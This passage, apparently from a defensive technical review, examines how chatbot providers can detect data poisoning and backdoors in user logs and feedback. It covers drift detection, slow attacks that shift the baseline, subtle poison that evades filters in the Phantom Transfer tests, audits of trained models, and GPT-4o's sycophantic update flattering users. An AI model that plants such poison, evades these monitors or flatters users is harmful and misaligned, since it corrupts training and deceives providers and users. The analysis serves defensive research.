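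*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to compare two models. It groups prompts into contexts, proposes one difference between the models' answers in each, and tests the proposals while limiting the expected share of false discoveries. A provider could do the same with two batches of prompts. The provider should form the groups using older data, because groups formed around oddities in the new batch would make those oddities look more significant than they are.

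### Repeated checks and slow attacks

Testing for change every day makes a false alarm more likely over time. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is 79%. Repeatedly testing the accumulated data also raises this probability, but more slowly. If a provider tests the month's data five times at equal intervals as it accumulates, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, the overall false alarm rate is about 14%.

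Checking less often would give an attack more time. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead carries weak evidence forward from one check to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The score starts at zero. At each check, the program adds the new z-score and subtracts an allowance k, then raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The allowance pulls the score back towards zero when there is no shift. The Page–Hinkley test, one of the drift detectors that Korycki and Krawczyk review, also accumulates differences between current and past values.

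Suppose an attacker sends 20 poisoned conversations a week into a topic that gets 10,000, and the poisoned ones differ from the rest by five standard deviations. Each week's z-score against a long history is about 1, which no weekly test would flag. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, CUSUM raises an alarm after about ten weeks on average, when the attacker has sent about 200 conversations. If nothing changes, it raises a false alarm about once in 900 weeks.

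That false alarm rate applies to one feature in one topic. A provider that tracks 5,000 such combinations would get five or six false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 10 would cut this to about two a year, but detecting the slow attack would then take about 20 weeks and 400 poisoned conversations. These figures also assume that nothing else is changing. CUSUM also adds up steady, harmless trends, so it would eventually raise an alarm about any habit that users gradually adopt.

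A provider can reduce those alarms by updating the reference window. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), another method in Korycki and Krawczyk's review, compares older and newer data within a window that changes length as the data changes. But if a provider uses each month's log as the reference for the next, a slow attack becomes part of the baseline. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that attackers can exploit this kind of adaptation by injecting a false change for the system to learn. Keeping an older, reviewed batch as a second reference is safer, though ordinary drift will make it increasingly outdated.

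## Deciding whether a flagged change is an attack

When a monitor flags a change, the provider has to work out whether an attacker caused it. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that another test on the same data can settle this alone.

### Triggers and ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture. No single training example looks wrong, because a cat in a hat is plausible and the label is correct.

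An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball", whatever else the photograph shows. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports similar weaknesses in published models that nobody had poisoned. In a chat log, the phrase "energy saving mode" might appear alongside praise for Tesla because an attacker planted the link, or because Tesla owners like talking about their cars.

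Every detector therefore relies on some assumption. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model, and an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average confidence in the expected label for examples with the feature when exactly k training examples contain it. A feature's strength is the change in g(k) when one more training example contains it. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in equally many training examples. The stated reason is that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

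The assumption allows Khaddaj and colleagues to prove that the poisoned examples are the only solution to an optimisation problem, provided that a simple formula can predict how the model responds to different training sets. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so they search for approximate solutions, remove the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the data, and retrain. In eight attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three points. They trained 100,000 models for each experiment. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight attacks.

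Some of the strongest features in a chat log are probably legitimate. For example, a few conversations about a newly released product can teach a model new facts, which would give the product's name a high score.

### Evidence about the cause

If a flagged change comes mostly from a few accounts, or from new ones, an attacker may have opened those accounts for the purpose. The change could also come from one person with a script, or from a service that is gaining users. A change that comes from established accounts with legitimate histories can still be an attack, because text planted through a company's "Summarize with AI" button arrives from accounts like these.

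A jump on the day of a product launch probably has an innocent cause, as the rise in Chinese prompts on Chatbot Arena did. But an attacker can wait for launch day, and templates often spread without any event on the provider's calendar. The event should also explain the content of the change. A new tax law would explain extra finance questions, but not answers that all recommend one bank.

The link between a narrow input and one unusual output deserves the most weight, since a backdoor can't work without it, but the provider's own model can also create that link. If the model tends to recommend a certain bank whenever someone mentions a budget, the pairing will appear often in honest users' conversations. The provider can check by sending each suspect prompt to the model that answered it, once as written and once without the odd phrase or instruction. If the recommendation appears both times,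 the model is more likely than an attacker to be the source.

How long a change lasts is harder to interpret. A change that lasts a few weeks could come from a brief attack or from exam season, and one that continues for months could come from a patient attacker or a real trend.

Motive is easy to find after the fact, because almost any change in a chatbot's recommendations benefits someone. A bank gains from a model poisoned to recommend its savings accounts, but also from an advertising campaign that prompts thousands of honest users to ask the chatbot about them.

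Several suspicious signs are weak evidence of an attack if one innocent cause explains them all. A new budgeting app could produce new accounts, identical wording and a sudden jump, and a provider that treated these as three independent reasons for suspicion would overstate the evidence for an attack. It is better to find the most plausible innocent explanation and check what it doesn't explain.

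### Real drift and adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a drift detector that distinguishes attacks from genuine changes in the data. They call genuine changes "valid drift" and changes injected by an attacker "adversarial drift". Adversarial drift can make a system adapt to a false change, stop it from adapting to a real one, or waste the time of the people who label new data.

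Their taxonomy has two kinds of attack. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker adds separate corrupted examples, such as scattered false ratings. These can distort how a system adapts to a real change, but shouldn't cause a false drift alarm by themselves. In concept-based poisoning, the corrupted examples form a coherent pattern that can cause a false alarm, such as 200 conversations that all reward the same claim about an invented animal.

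The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the data it receives. When the data changes, the reconstruction error rises. The detector tracks the trend in this error from batch to batch and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. Two additions are meant to keep poison from affecting the detector. One limits the influence of extreme examples on each training step, and the other switches off inputs that resemble noise.

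Korycki and Krawczyk tested it on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, from fields such as physics and network security. For instance-based attacks, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a wrong label at random. For concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. The maximum was 25,000 examples, or about 0.3% of the largest stream.

Korycki and Krawczyk judged each detector by the accuracy of a classifier that used it to time its updates. With the five existing detectors, accuracy eventually fell below random guessing under concept-based attacks. Accuracy declined much less with the new detector under both kinds of attack. Under concept-based attacks, their summary score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for the new detector and from 0.26 to 0.74 for the existing detector with the best average rank. These scores are hard to interpret because the formula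 defines the score as the share of performance lost, which would make low values better, but the researchers treat high values as better.

The experiments also did not test whether the detector could tell valid changes from adversarial ones, only whether the classifier stayed accurate. None of the streams contained chat text, and random label flips are closer to what Korycki and Krawczyk call noise than to a crafted attack. They also expect valid drift to become more common over time and attacks to be periodic and small, but a slow attacker or a short exam season would contradict this.

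### How an attacker can shift the baseline

A slow attack can become part of the baseline in other monitoring systems too. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this problem in a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector learned the normal pattern from one week of data, flagged departures from it the next week, and then retrained on the newer data. Innocent events, such as a sudden crowd of visitors or a broken device, could also trigger it.

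The attacker in the study added extra traffic to a route so that the detector would miss a later flood of traffic on the same route. Before any poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of floods. When the attacker raised traffic on the route by 5% a week, the detector missed about half of them after three weeks. Achieving the same result in a single week would have required an increase of about 18%. The system discarded whatever it had flagged and learned from the rest, but this caught only about 5% of the added traffic when the increase was 5% a week or less.

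Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic for attacks lasting several weeks because six months of real traffic varied too much for the detector to work consistently. They say the general difficulty is that a detector cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning. Their defence replaces averages and variances with robust statistics based on medians.

Comparing new logs with a fixed, reviewed reference window also helps. Suppose 1% of answers about savings recommend a certain bank, and an attacker increases this share by a fifth every month. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the share is 50% above the previous month's will never detect the change, although the share reaches about 3% after six months. If the monitor instead compares each month's share with the 1% in the fixed window, it raises an alarm in the third month.

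Ordinary trends will also set off the fixed-window monitor. If the share of text generation on WildChat grew steadily, at about 5% a month, the monitor would have raised an alarm in the ninth month. A provider therefore needs to replace the window occasionally, but only after people have explained the differences between the old and new windows. It also needs a first window that it has some reason to trust, such as conversations from before it began training on user feedback.

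### Harm without an attacker

User feedback may have damaged GPT-4o without anyone intending it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

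OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its later post is more specific and more tentative. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI lists changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (also quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). So OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to the ratings alone, and its explanation involves no attacker.

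Checking for evidence of an attack would not have helped here, because the ratings came from ordinary users and the change affected the model's general manner rather than its answer to one odd phrase. A provider that checks only for malice could approve data that makes its model worse. The case also suggests that testing one change at a time has limits, since each of these changes looked good to OpenAI until it combined them.

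### From alarm to decision

A provider has to decide what to do about the data and what to do about the people who supplied it. Removing 300 conversations from a million loses almost no training data, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify it. Suspending an account or accusing a company requires much better evidence. Making the two decisions separately lets the provider protect the next model without first determining what anyone intended.

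The first step is to quarantine the suspect slice, which means keeping it out of training without deleting it. The slice should include near-copies and reworded versions of the flagged conversations, because the monitor may have caught only part of an attack. Training can proceed on the rest of the log.

Reviewers then read a random sample of the slice. If 5% of the slice is poisoned, a sample of 59 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. If only 1% is poisoned, the same chance requires 299 conversations. Reviewers should see these conversations mixed with similar ones from the reference window, without knowing which are which, because almost any prompt looks odd to someone who has been told it is suspicious.

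Next, a small team with access to account records checks when the accounts were opened, which networks they used and what else they did. This step reveals a lot about users, so it makes sense to do it only for alarms that still look suspicious after the review.

If the cause is still unclear, the provider can fine-tune a small model twice, once with the suspect slice and once with an equal number of ordinary conversations on the same topics. The two runs should otherwise use the same data and settings, and the provider should repeat each with several random starting points to measure how much results vary by chance. The provider then compares the models on prompts with the suspect phrase, prompts with a similar phrase, and ordinary prompts. In Khaddaj's notation, the difference between the models estimates g(k) − g(0), the total effect of the k suspect examples.

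Removing only half the slice could give false reassurance. In one of Khaddaj's experiments, 5% of the images were poisoned, and having more or fewer poisoned examples made almost no difference to models trained on random halves of the data, because they already had enough to learn the backdoor fully. The difference reappeared when the team trained on 30% of the data.

A difference between the two trial models shows that the slice affected what the model learned, but not that somebody planted it. A slice about a new tax law should also change the answers. If there is no difference, the trial model may have failed to learn the backdoor. Using a model from the same family as the real one, with the settings planned for the real run, reduces this risk, as does a final test on the full mixture of data and reward signals.

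The provider can then keep, down-weight or remove the slice. Keeping it makes sense when the slice reflects a real change in what people want, even an abrupt one. Down-weighting works for honest material that is too common, such as a template that one app sent 50,000 times. It is a poor choice for suspected poison, because an attack with 200 examples could still work with half of them. If the trial shows an unwanted effect, the provider should remove the examples that caused it, whoever sent them.

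### Audits of the finished model

Two studies from 2026 look for poisoning in a trained model without seeing its training data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, along with clean versions for comparison. The defender can inspect the model and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger.

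The most successful search simply added each of about 24,000 random vocabulary items, plus the real trigger, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the items by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three other, more sophisticated searches never found it, and no method reliably exposed every backdoor. The sophisticated searches did find other strings that broke the model's safeguards, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that unusually weak safeguards are themselves a warning sign.

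The test was easier than a real audit because its list of phrases included the real trigger, which an auditor might not think of. A chatbot provider can partly solve this by trying the phrases its log monitors flagged. Testing 20 of them on 150 prompts takes 3,000 responses, compared with 3.6 million for the full list. Most of the models were also trained on data that was 10% poisoned, far more than a provider would expect in its logs.

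*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from to look for attacks in which a whole task, such as writing verse, brings out the planted content without a trigger phrase. The method first measures how much the two models' next-word predictions differ on 141 tasks and picks the three tasks with the largest differences. Ordinary fine-tuning changes these predictions too, so both models then answer prompts from those three tasks. The method raises an alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original model's.

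They tested it on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report few false alarms on clean models, and detection was better for stronger attacks. But an attack that worked in 40% of answers would fall below the threshold. The method could also miss the bank attack, because it ignores words that the original model used even once, and an ordinary chatbot might already mention the bank occasionally.

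### One ambiguous alarm

Suppose a phrase monitor flags a new template that begins "Act as my money coach". It appears in 300 of a month's million conversations, from 260 accounts. One bank is recommended in 86 of the 300 responses, or 29%, compared with 2% of ordinary answers about savings. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A personal finance website published the template that month, which would be an innocent explanation for the wording, the number of users and the sudden start. It wouldn't explain the bank, so the provider quarantines all 300 conversations.

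Reviewers read 60 of the 300 conversations and find that 17 contain an added sentence telling the chatbot to put the bank first. They then search all 300 for that sentence and find it in 84, and the chatbot recommends the bank in 80 of those. It recommends the bank in only six of the other 216, or about 3%. The popular template therefore looks harmless, and the added sentence explains nearly all of the unusual result.

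The 84 conversations come from 70 accounts. Fifty-eight of the accounts sent one conversation each and have long, varied histories, so they probably belong to people who clicked a button or copied a prompt without noticing the extra sentence. The other 12 accounts were opened that month on the same rented network. They sent the remaining 26 conversations, gave every answer a thumbs up and did nothing else. They could belong to someone trying to influence the next model, or to a marketing agency checking that its button works.

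The provider runs the trial with and without the 84 conversations. When a prompt includes the opening words of the added sentence but doesn't name the bank, the model trained on the conversations recommends the bank in 31% of answers, and the model trained without them does so in 2%. On ordinary savings questions, the rates are 3% and 2%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

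The provider removes the 84 conversations and returns the other 216 to the training set. It keeps the 58 users' other conversations, leaves the 12 new accounts' conversations out of training while it watches those accounts, and searches earlier months for the added sentence. It suspends nobody, because it still can't tell whether the 12 accounts belong to an attacker or the agency.

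## How reliable the monitors are

Tracing one alarm to a planted sentence takes reviewers, investigators and several training runs. A provider can do that for a few alarms a month but not for thousands, so a monitor's value depends heavily on how many false alarms it raises for each real one.

### Rare poison and false alarms

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 conversations in a log of a million, or one in 4,000. Experiments suggest that this could be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly's backdoors needed 50 to 90 examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that about 50 worked in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, although their attacker wrote both the prompts and the responses.

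A detector with a true positive rate of 90% would catch 225 of the 250. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 clean conversations, so only 2% of its roughly 10,200 flags would be poisoned. The general formula is:

precision = T × p / [T × p + F × (1 − p)]

T is the true positive rate, F is the false positive rate, and p is the poisoned share of the log. In the table, T is fixed at 90% and a reviewer is assumed to spend two minutes on each flagged conversation.

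| False positive rate | Conversations flagged | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,200 | 0.4% | 1,674 |
| 1% | 10,200 | 2% | 341 |
| 0.1% | 1,225 | 18% | 41 |
| 0.01% | 325 | 69% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 235 | 96% | 8 |

One person would need more than eight weeks of full-time work to read a single month's flags at a false positive rate of 1%, but less than a day and a half at 0.01%. Raising the true positive rate hardly helps, because catching all 250 conversations at a false positive rate of 1% would raise precision only from 2.2% to 2.4%. In a month without an attack, every flag is false, and reviewers who have found nothing for months may start to clear flags too quickly.

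The hours in the table are probably too high for logs full of templates, because a reviewer can read a few examples of a template instead of thousands of copies. A provider can also run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If each has a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair catches about 200 poisoned conversations and raises 100 false alarms, for a precision of 67%. Their mistakes are usually related, though. For example, a new template with odd tags could set off a phrase monitor, a clustering method and a test for shift.

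Few detectors in the published tests come close to a false positive rate of 0.01%. When He and colleagues poisoned 1% of their film reviews, their test wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones, which would mean 190,000 false alarms in a million conversations. Chen and Zhang reported a rate of zero for their response clustering on about 9,900 clean translation examples, but that sample is too small to show that the rate is below 0.01%. If a detector makes no mistakes on n clean examples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 9,900 examples that is 0.03%, or 300 false alarms in a million. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean examples with no mistakes.

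This problem does not show up in some common measures. A detector that catches 90% of the poison at a 1% false positive rate would have a ROC-AUC of roughly 0.95, which looks excellent, but its precision here is 2%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, where one item in a hundred is malicious and a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate raises about as many false alarms as correct ones. They recommend reporting precision and recall for rare events, and discussing how much work the false positives create.

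### The Phantom Transfer tests

A low false positive rate is useful only if the detector can detect the poison. Draganov and colleagues tested this in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, later revised), mainly with their word-frequency filter and a model judge. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed every example that matched one.

Each filter also had an informed version, for a defender who knows far more than a real one would. The informed word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. The informed judge received a description of the attack, including its target, its method and the model that wrote the responses.

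Draganov and colleagues first tried the uninformed filters on a conventional backdoor with a trigger word. They then tried both versions of the filters on four datasets of subtle poison, meant to make a model favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The table gives the share of examples each filter flagged.

| Examples | Word-frequency filter | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
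| Poisoned with a trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, in the same dataset | 0% | 6% |
| Clean, in a dataset with no poison | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Subtle poison | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Subtle poison, informed filters | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Both filters worked well on the trigger word. The judge's 6% there came from examples without the trigger that were objectionable for other reasons, so a provider might have wanted to remove them anyway.

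Neither filter flagged more than 6% of the subtle poison, even when informed. Both flagged it about as often as clean data, or less often, so the flags carried almost no information. The word filter mostly reacted to the formatting of code. In a typical poisoned example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." Draganov and colleagues saw nothing wrong with such examples, though they did not formally test human reviewers. The precision calculation assumes that a reviewer who reads a poisoned conversation will recognise it, which may be false for poison like this.

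The informed judge did better against other covert attacks. In a dataset about Israeli dishes, it caught every poisoned example with no false positives, while the informed word filter caught none of them. So one filter can completely miss an attack that another easily catches, and knowing what to look for helps a great deal.

### What happened after filtering

Draganov and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. The table gives the share of answers from GPT-4.1 Mini that named the attacker's target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

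| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Every response reworded | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

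With only 50 questions, differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance, so the clustering and outlier methods did little better than removing examples at random. But rewording every response with another model cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic for this model, though none of the reworded datasets was safe to train on.

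Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same four kinds of poison chose the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five categories. Removing everything it flagged stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three.

The experiment's design explains part of these failures. GPT-5.1-mini had already screened the subtle poison, and only examples it passed went into the datasets. Its low score as a judge is therefore unsurprising, and a judge built on a different model might have caught more.

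The clustering and outlier results are even harder to apply elsewhere. These methods look for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, but every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so an isolation forest that discarded the oddest examples still left poisoned ones behind. Draganov and colleagues also ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE on embeddings from a general-purpose text model, whereas those methods normally use the internal activations of a model trained on the suspect data. These failures don't show how the methods would perform on a log with 250 poisoned conversations in a million.

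### How far the result applies to user logs

In all these experiments, the attacker controlled the responses. A user of a hosted model can influence them only through the conversation, so the log contains any instructions the user gives, and a monitor can read them. Hillel's random-choice prompts are exposed to monitoring in the same way.

The attack's effect also depended on the poisoned share of the training set. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The success of Souly's backdoors depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples instead. If subtle poison does need a large share, it would be very hard to use against a big log. A 40% share of a million conversations is 400,000, which would be one of the largest templates or account networks in the log and easy to notice by volume alone.

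The kind of prompt also mattered. When Draganov and colleagues used 5,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, more than half of the model's answers named the target. With 5,000 prompts that left less room for variation, fewer than 20% did. Chat logs contain plenty of both kinds of prompt. All the training responses were short because the datasets were also meant to teach the model to be concise. The experiments covered only training on example responses, not training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

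The result should worry a provider most when data is submitted directly. A contractor might write an entire batch of examples, or the provider might download a public dataset from an unknown source. Such a batch could be wholly poisoned, as in the experiments, and could make up most of a small fine-tuning set. No filter in these tests would have made that safe, so the provider would need to know who produced the data and how.

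Questioning the finished model gave mixed results. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences and used a second model to flag signs of a problem. It flagged every evaluation of the standard attack, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a provider using this check would have to investigate many clean models. The same questions were much less effective against another version of the attack, in which the preference appeared only when the prompt mentioned a related subject.

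### Averaging a whole dataset

A bias that nobody can see in one example may show up in the average of thousands. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used this idea on the kind of data that had defeated the filters. They convert every response into an embedding φ and compare it with the embeddings of clean responses to the same prompt:

Φ = average over all examples of [φ(response) − average φ(clean responses)]

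The subtraction is meant to remove the prompt's contribution, such as the topic of cooking when a question about cooking gets an answer about cooking. The result is a direction in which the whole dataset leans. A program then compares this direction with the embeddings of several hundred candidate topics and lists the 20 closest. Jürß and Liò counted a bias as found if any of the 20 was related to it.

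The results depended on where the clean responses came from. When the model that had written the poisoned responses also supplied the clean ones, the method found the right topic 97% of the time and wrongly matched another topic 7% of the time. When other models supplied the clean responses, the rates were 57% and 11%. Jürß and Liò summarise each pair of rates with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. It was 0.83 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

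The harder case is the realistic one for direct submission, because a provider rarely knows which model wrote the examples. For hosted interaction the provider does know, but the subtraction could remove the evidence. If a user's prompt made the model praise a bank, the same model will probably praise the bank again when the program asks it for a clean response.

Dilution also makes poisoning harder to detect. Every dataset in this test was wholly poisoned and had a single bias. If only 250 conversations in a million are poisoned, they shift the average by one four-thousandth as much as a wholly poisoned dataset would. A provider could average each contractor's batch or each group of linked accounts separately, which would undo most of the dilution if one attacker had written the entire batch or group.

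The method also identifies only a general topic. It often failed to distinguish Reagan from Stalin, or New York from the United Kingdom, and it can't detect whether a dataset is for or against a subject. A provider could use it to choose which batches to investigate, but would need other evidence before rejecting one.

### Attackers who know the monitor

Checking conversations one at a time has some limits that better detectors can't remove. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that individually harmless training examples can do harm together. Providers also can't rely on filters that keep only well-written, informative examples. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the examples these filters keep still weaken a model's safety training.

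A high score on a fixed set of attacks can also overstate a monitor's reliability. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that defences look much stronger than they are when tested only on attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

Research on Chatbot Arena's voting shows how attackers can get past successive checks by changing how they vote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) considers attackers who want to promote one model and must decide how to vote when that model is absent. If they always give the same vote, a check for duplicate votes catches them. If they vote at random, they pass that check, but a statistical comparison with normal voters catches them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that attackers who copy the public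 ranking can pass that comparison too. An evaluation that tested only repeated or random votes would have made the monitoring look reliable.

### What a fair test needs

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers that used machine learning, all from leading security conferences, for ten common flaws. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers to some extent used information that a defender would not have. More than half tested their systems only in the laboratory, and more than half did not properly consider an attacker who targets the detector. Each of these flaws can make a poisoning monitor look better than it is.

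A fair test of a log monitor would make poison realistically rare, with 50, 90 or 250 poisoned conversations in a log of a million. It would also include months with no poison, since a provider will see many of those. Most of the experiments with text classifiers and fine-tuning sets used poison rates between 1% and 20%. A detector may work well at those rates only because there are enough poisoned examples to form their own cluster or dominate a word's statistics.

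The test should also run in chronological order. Researchers would choose the features and thresholds using earlier months, then run the monitor unchanged on later months. If they shuffle the months together, the reference window already contains next month's templates and news, and the monitor will raise fewer false alarms than it would in use. Setting a cut-off from the true amount of poison, as Furukawa and Oprea did, creates the same problem. The later months need to include ordinary changes, such as exam season, a new model and a popular app, because these cause most of the false alarms that a provider would have to explain.

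Planted examples can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to poisoning. Arp and colleagues demonstrate this with Android malware. One detector found 96% of the malware when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, but 85% when all the apps came from Google's store. The address of Google's store was one of the five most useful clues that an app was harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless in both tests.

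A poisoning test could go wrong in the same way. If a language model writes all the planted conversations and people wrote the rest, a detector could score well just by recognising the model's style. Researchers can check for this by having the same model write an equal number of harmless conversations and planting those too. If the detector flags both kinds, it is picking up the model's style. Guo's test used a similar control, pairing every attacking account with a matching honest one.

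A realistic test would vary the accounts behind the attacks as much as the text. Some attacks would come from a single busy account, some from hundreds of accounts used once, and some from old accounts with long, sincere histories. The rest of the log should keep its shared addresses, resellers and people with only one conversation, even though nobody knows how to label them, because Arp and colleagues warn that dropping uncertain examples from the test data also biases the result.

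Testing a monitor also requires someone to play an attacker who adapts. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. A separate team could read the monitor's design, plan an attack around it, check whether the attack got through, and try again. The monitor's score would be its result after several rounds. The team should also show that each attack still changes a trained model, because examples too weak to teach the model anything can evade almost any monitor.

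Evaluations of a new detector should also compare it with simple ones. Arp and colleagues found that a linear model outperformed a neural network at finding vulnerable code on the network's own benchmark. Similarly, a count of reviews identified Guo's invented accounts far better than the new poisoning score did. For a chat log, reasonable baselines would be a count of duplicates, a cap on each user's contributions and a list of new phrases.

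Finally, the same true positive rate can result from very different outcomes. Suppose ten attackers each submit 250 conversations and a monitor catches 90% of the total. It may have caught 225 from each attacker, leaving 25 apiece, which is fewer than Souly's backdoors needed. Or it may have caught every conversation from nine attackers and none from the tenth, leaving 250 from a single attack in the training set. Researchers should therefore report how many attacks still work after filtering. Measuring this well would take many attacks. If a monitor stops 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 68% to 99%.

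### No known test on real logs

No published test appears to plant known poison in a real chatbot's log, keep the real accounts and dates, and measure what these monitors find. Existing datasets and studies each cover part of the problem. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain real conversations but no labels for poison. Poisoning experiments label the poison, but most use small or artificial datasets without accounts. Anthropic's work with Clio found real networks of accounts, but nobody knows how many it missed.

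The closest test is probably the one on 50 real voters in *Chatbot Arena*, though there is no evidence that its anomalous users wanted to influence a model. The test was also small and produced only one false alarm, so the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. On a service with a million users, that would mean between 1,000 and 200,000 people wrongly flagged.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) added hostile votes to about 55,000 real ones from the same site. It assumed all the original votes were sincere, and it measured how far the rankings moved, not how well a detector could find the added votes. In October 2024, its researchers also used a program to send 100 queries to the live site, and the queries got past both services the site used to block bots. A provider therefore can't assume that each account in its log belongs to a person,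 even if it tries to block bots.

A provider could run the missing test itself. One team would plant poisoned conversations in a private copy of a past log. Another team would run the usual monitors and reviews without knowing whether anything had been planted. Afterwards the provider would delete the copy so that the poison never reached a real model. It could publish the detection rates without publishing any conversations. Some companies may already have done this, but none seems to have reported the results.
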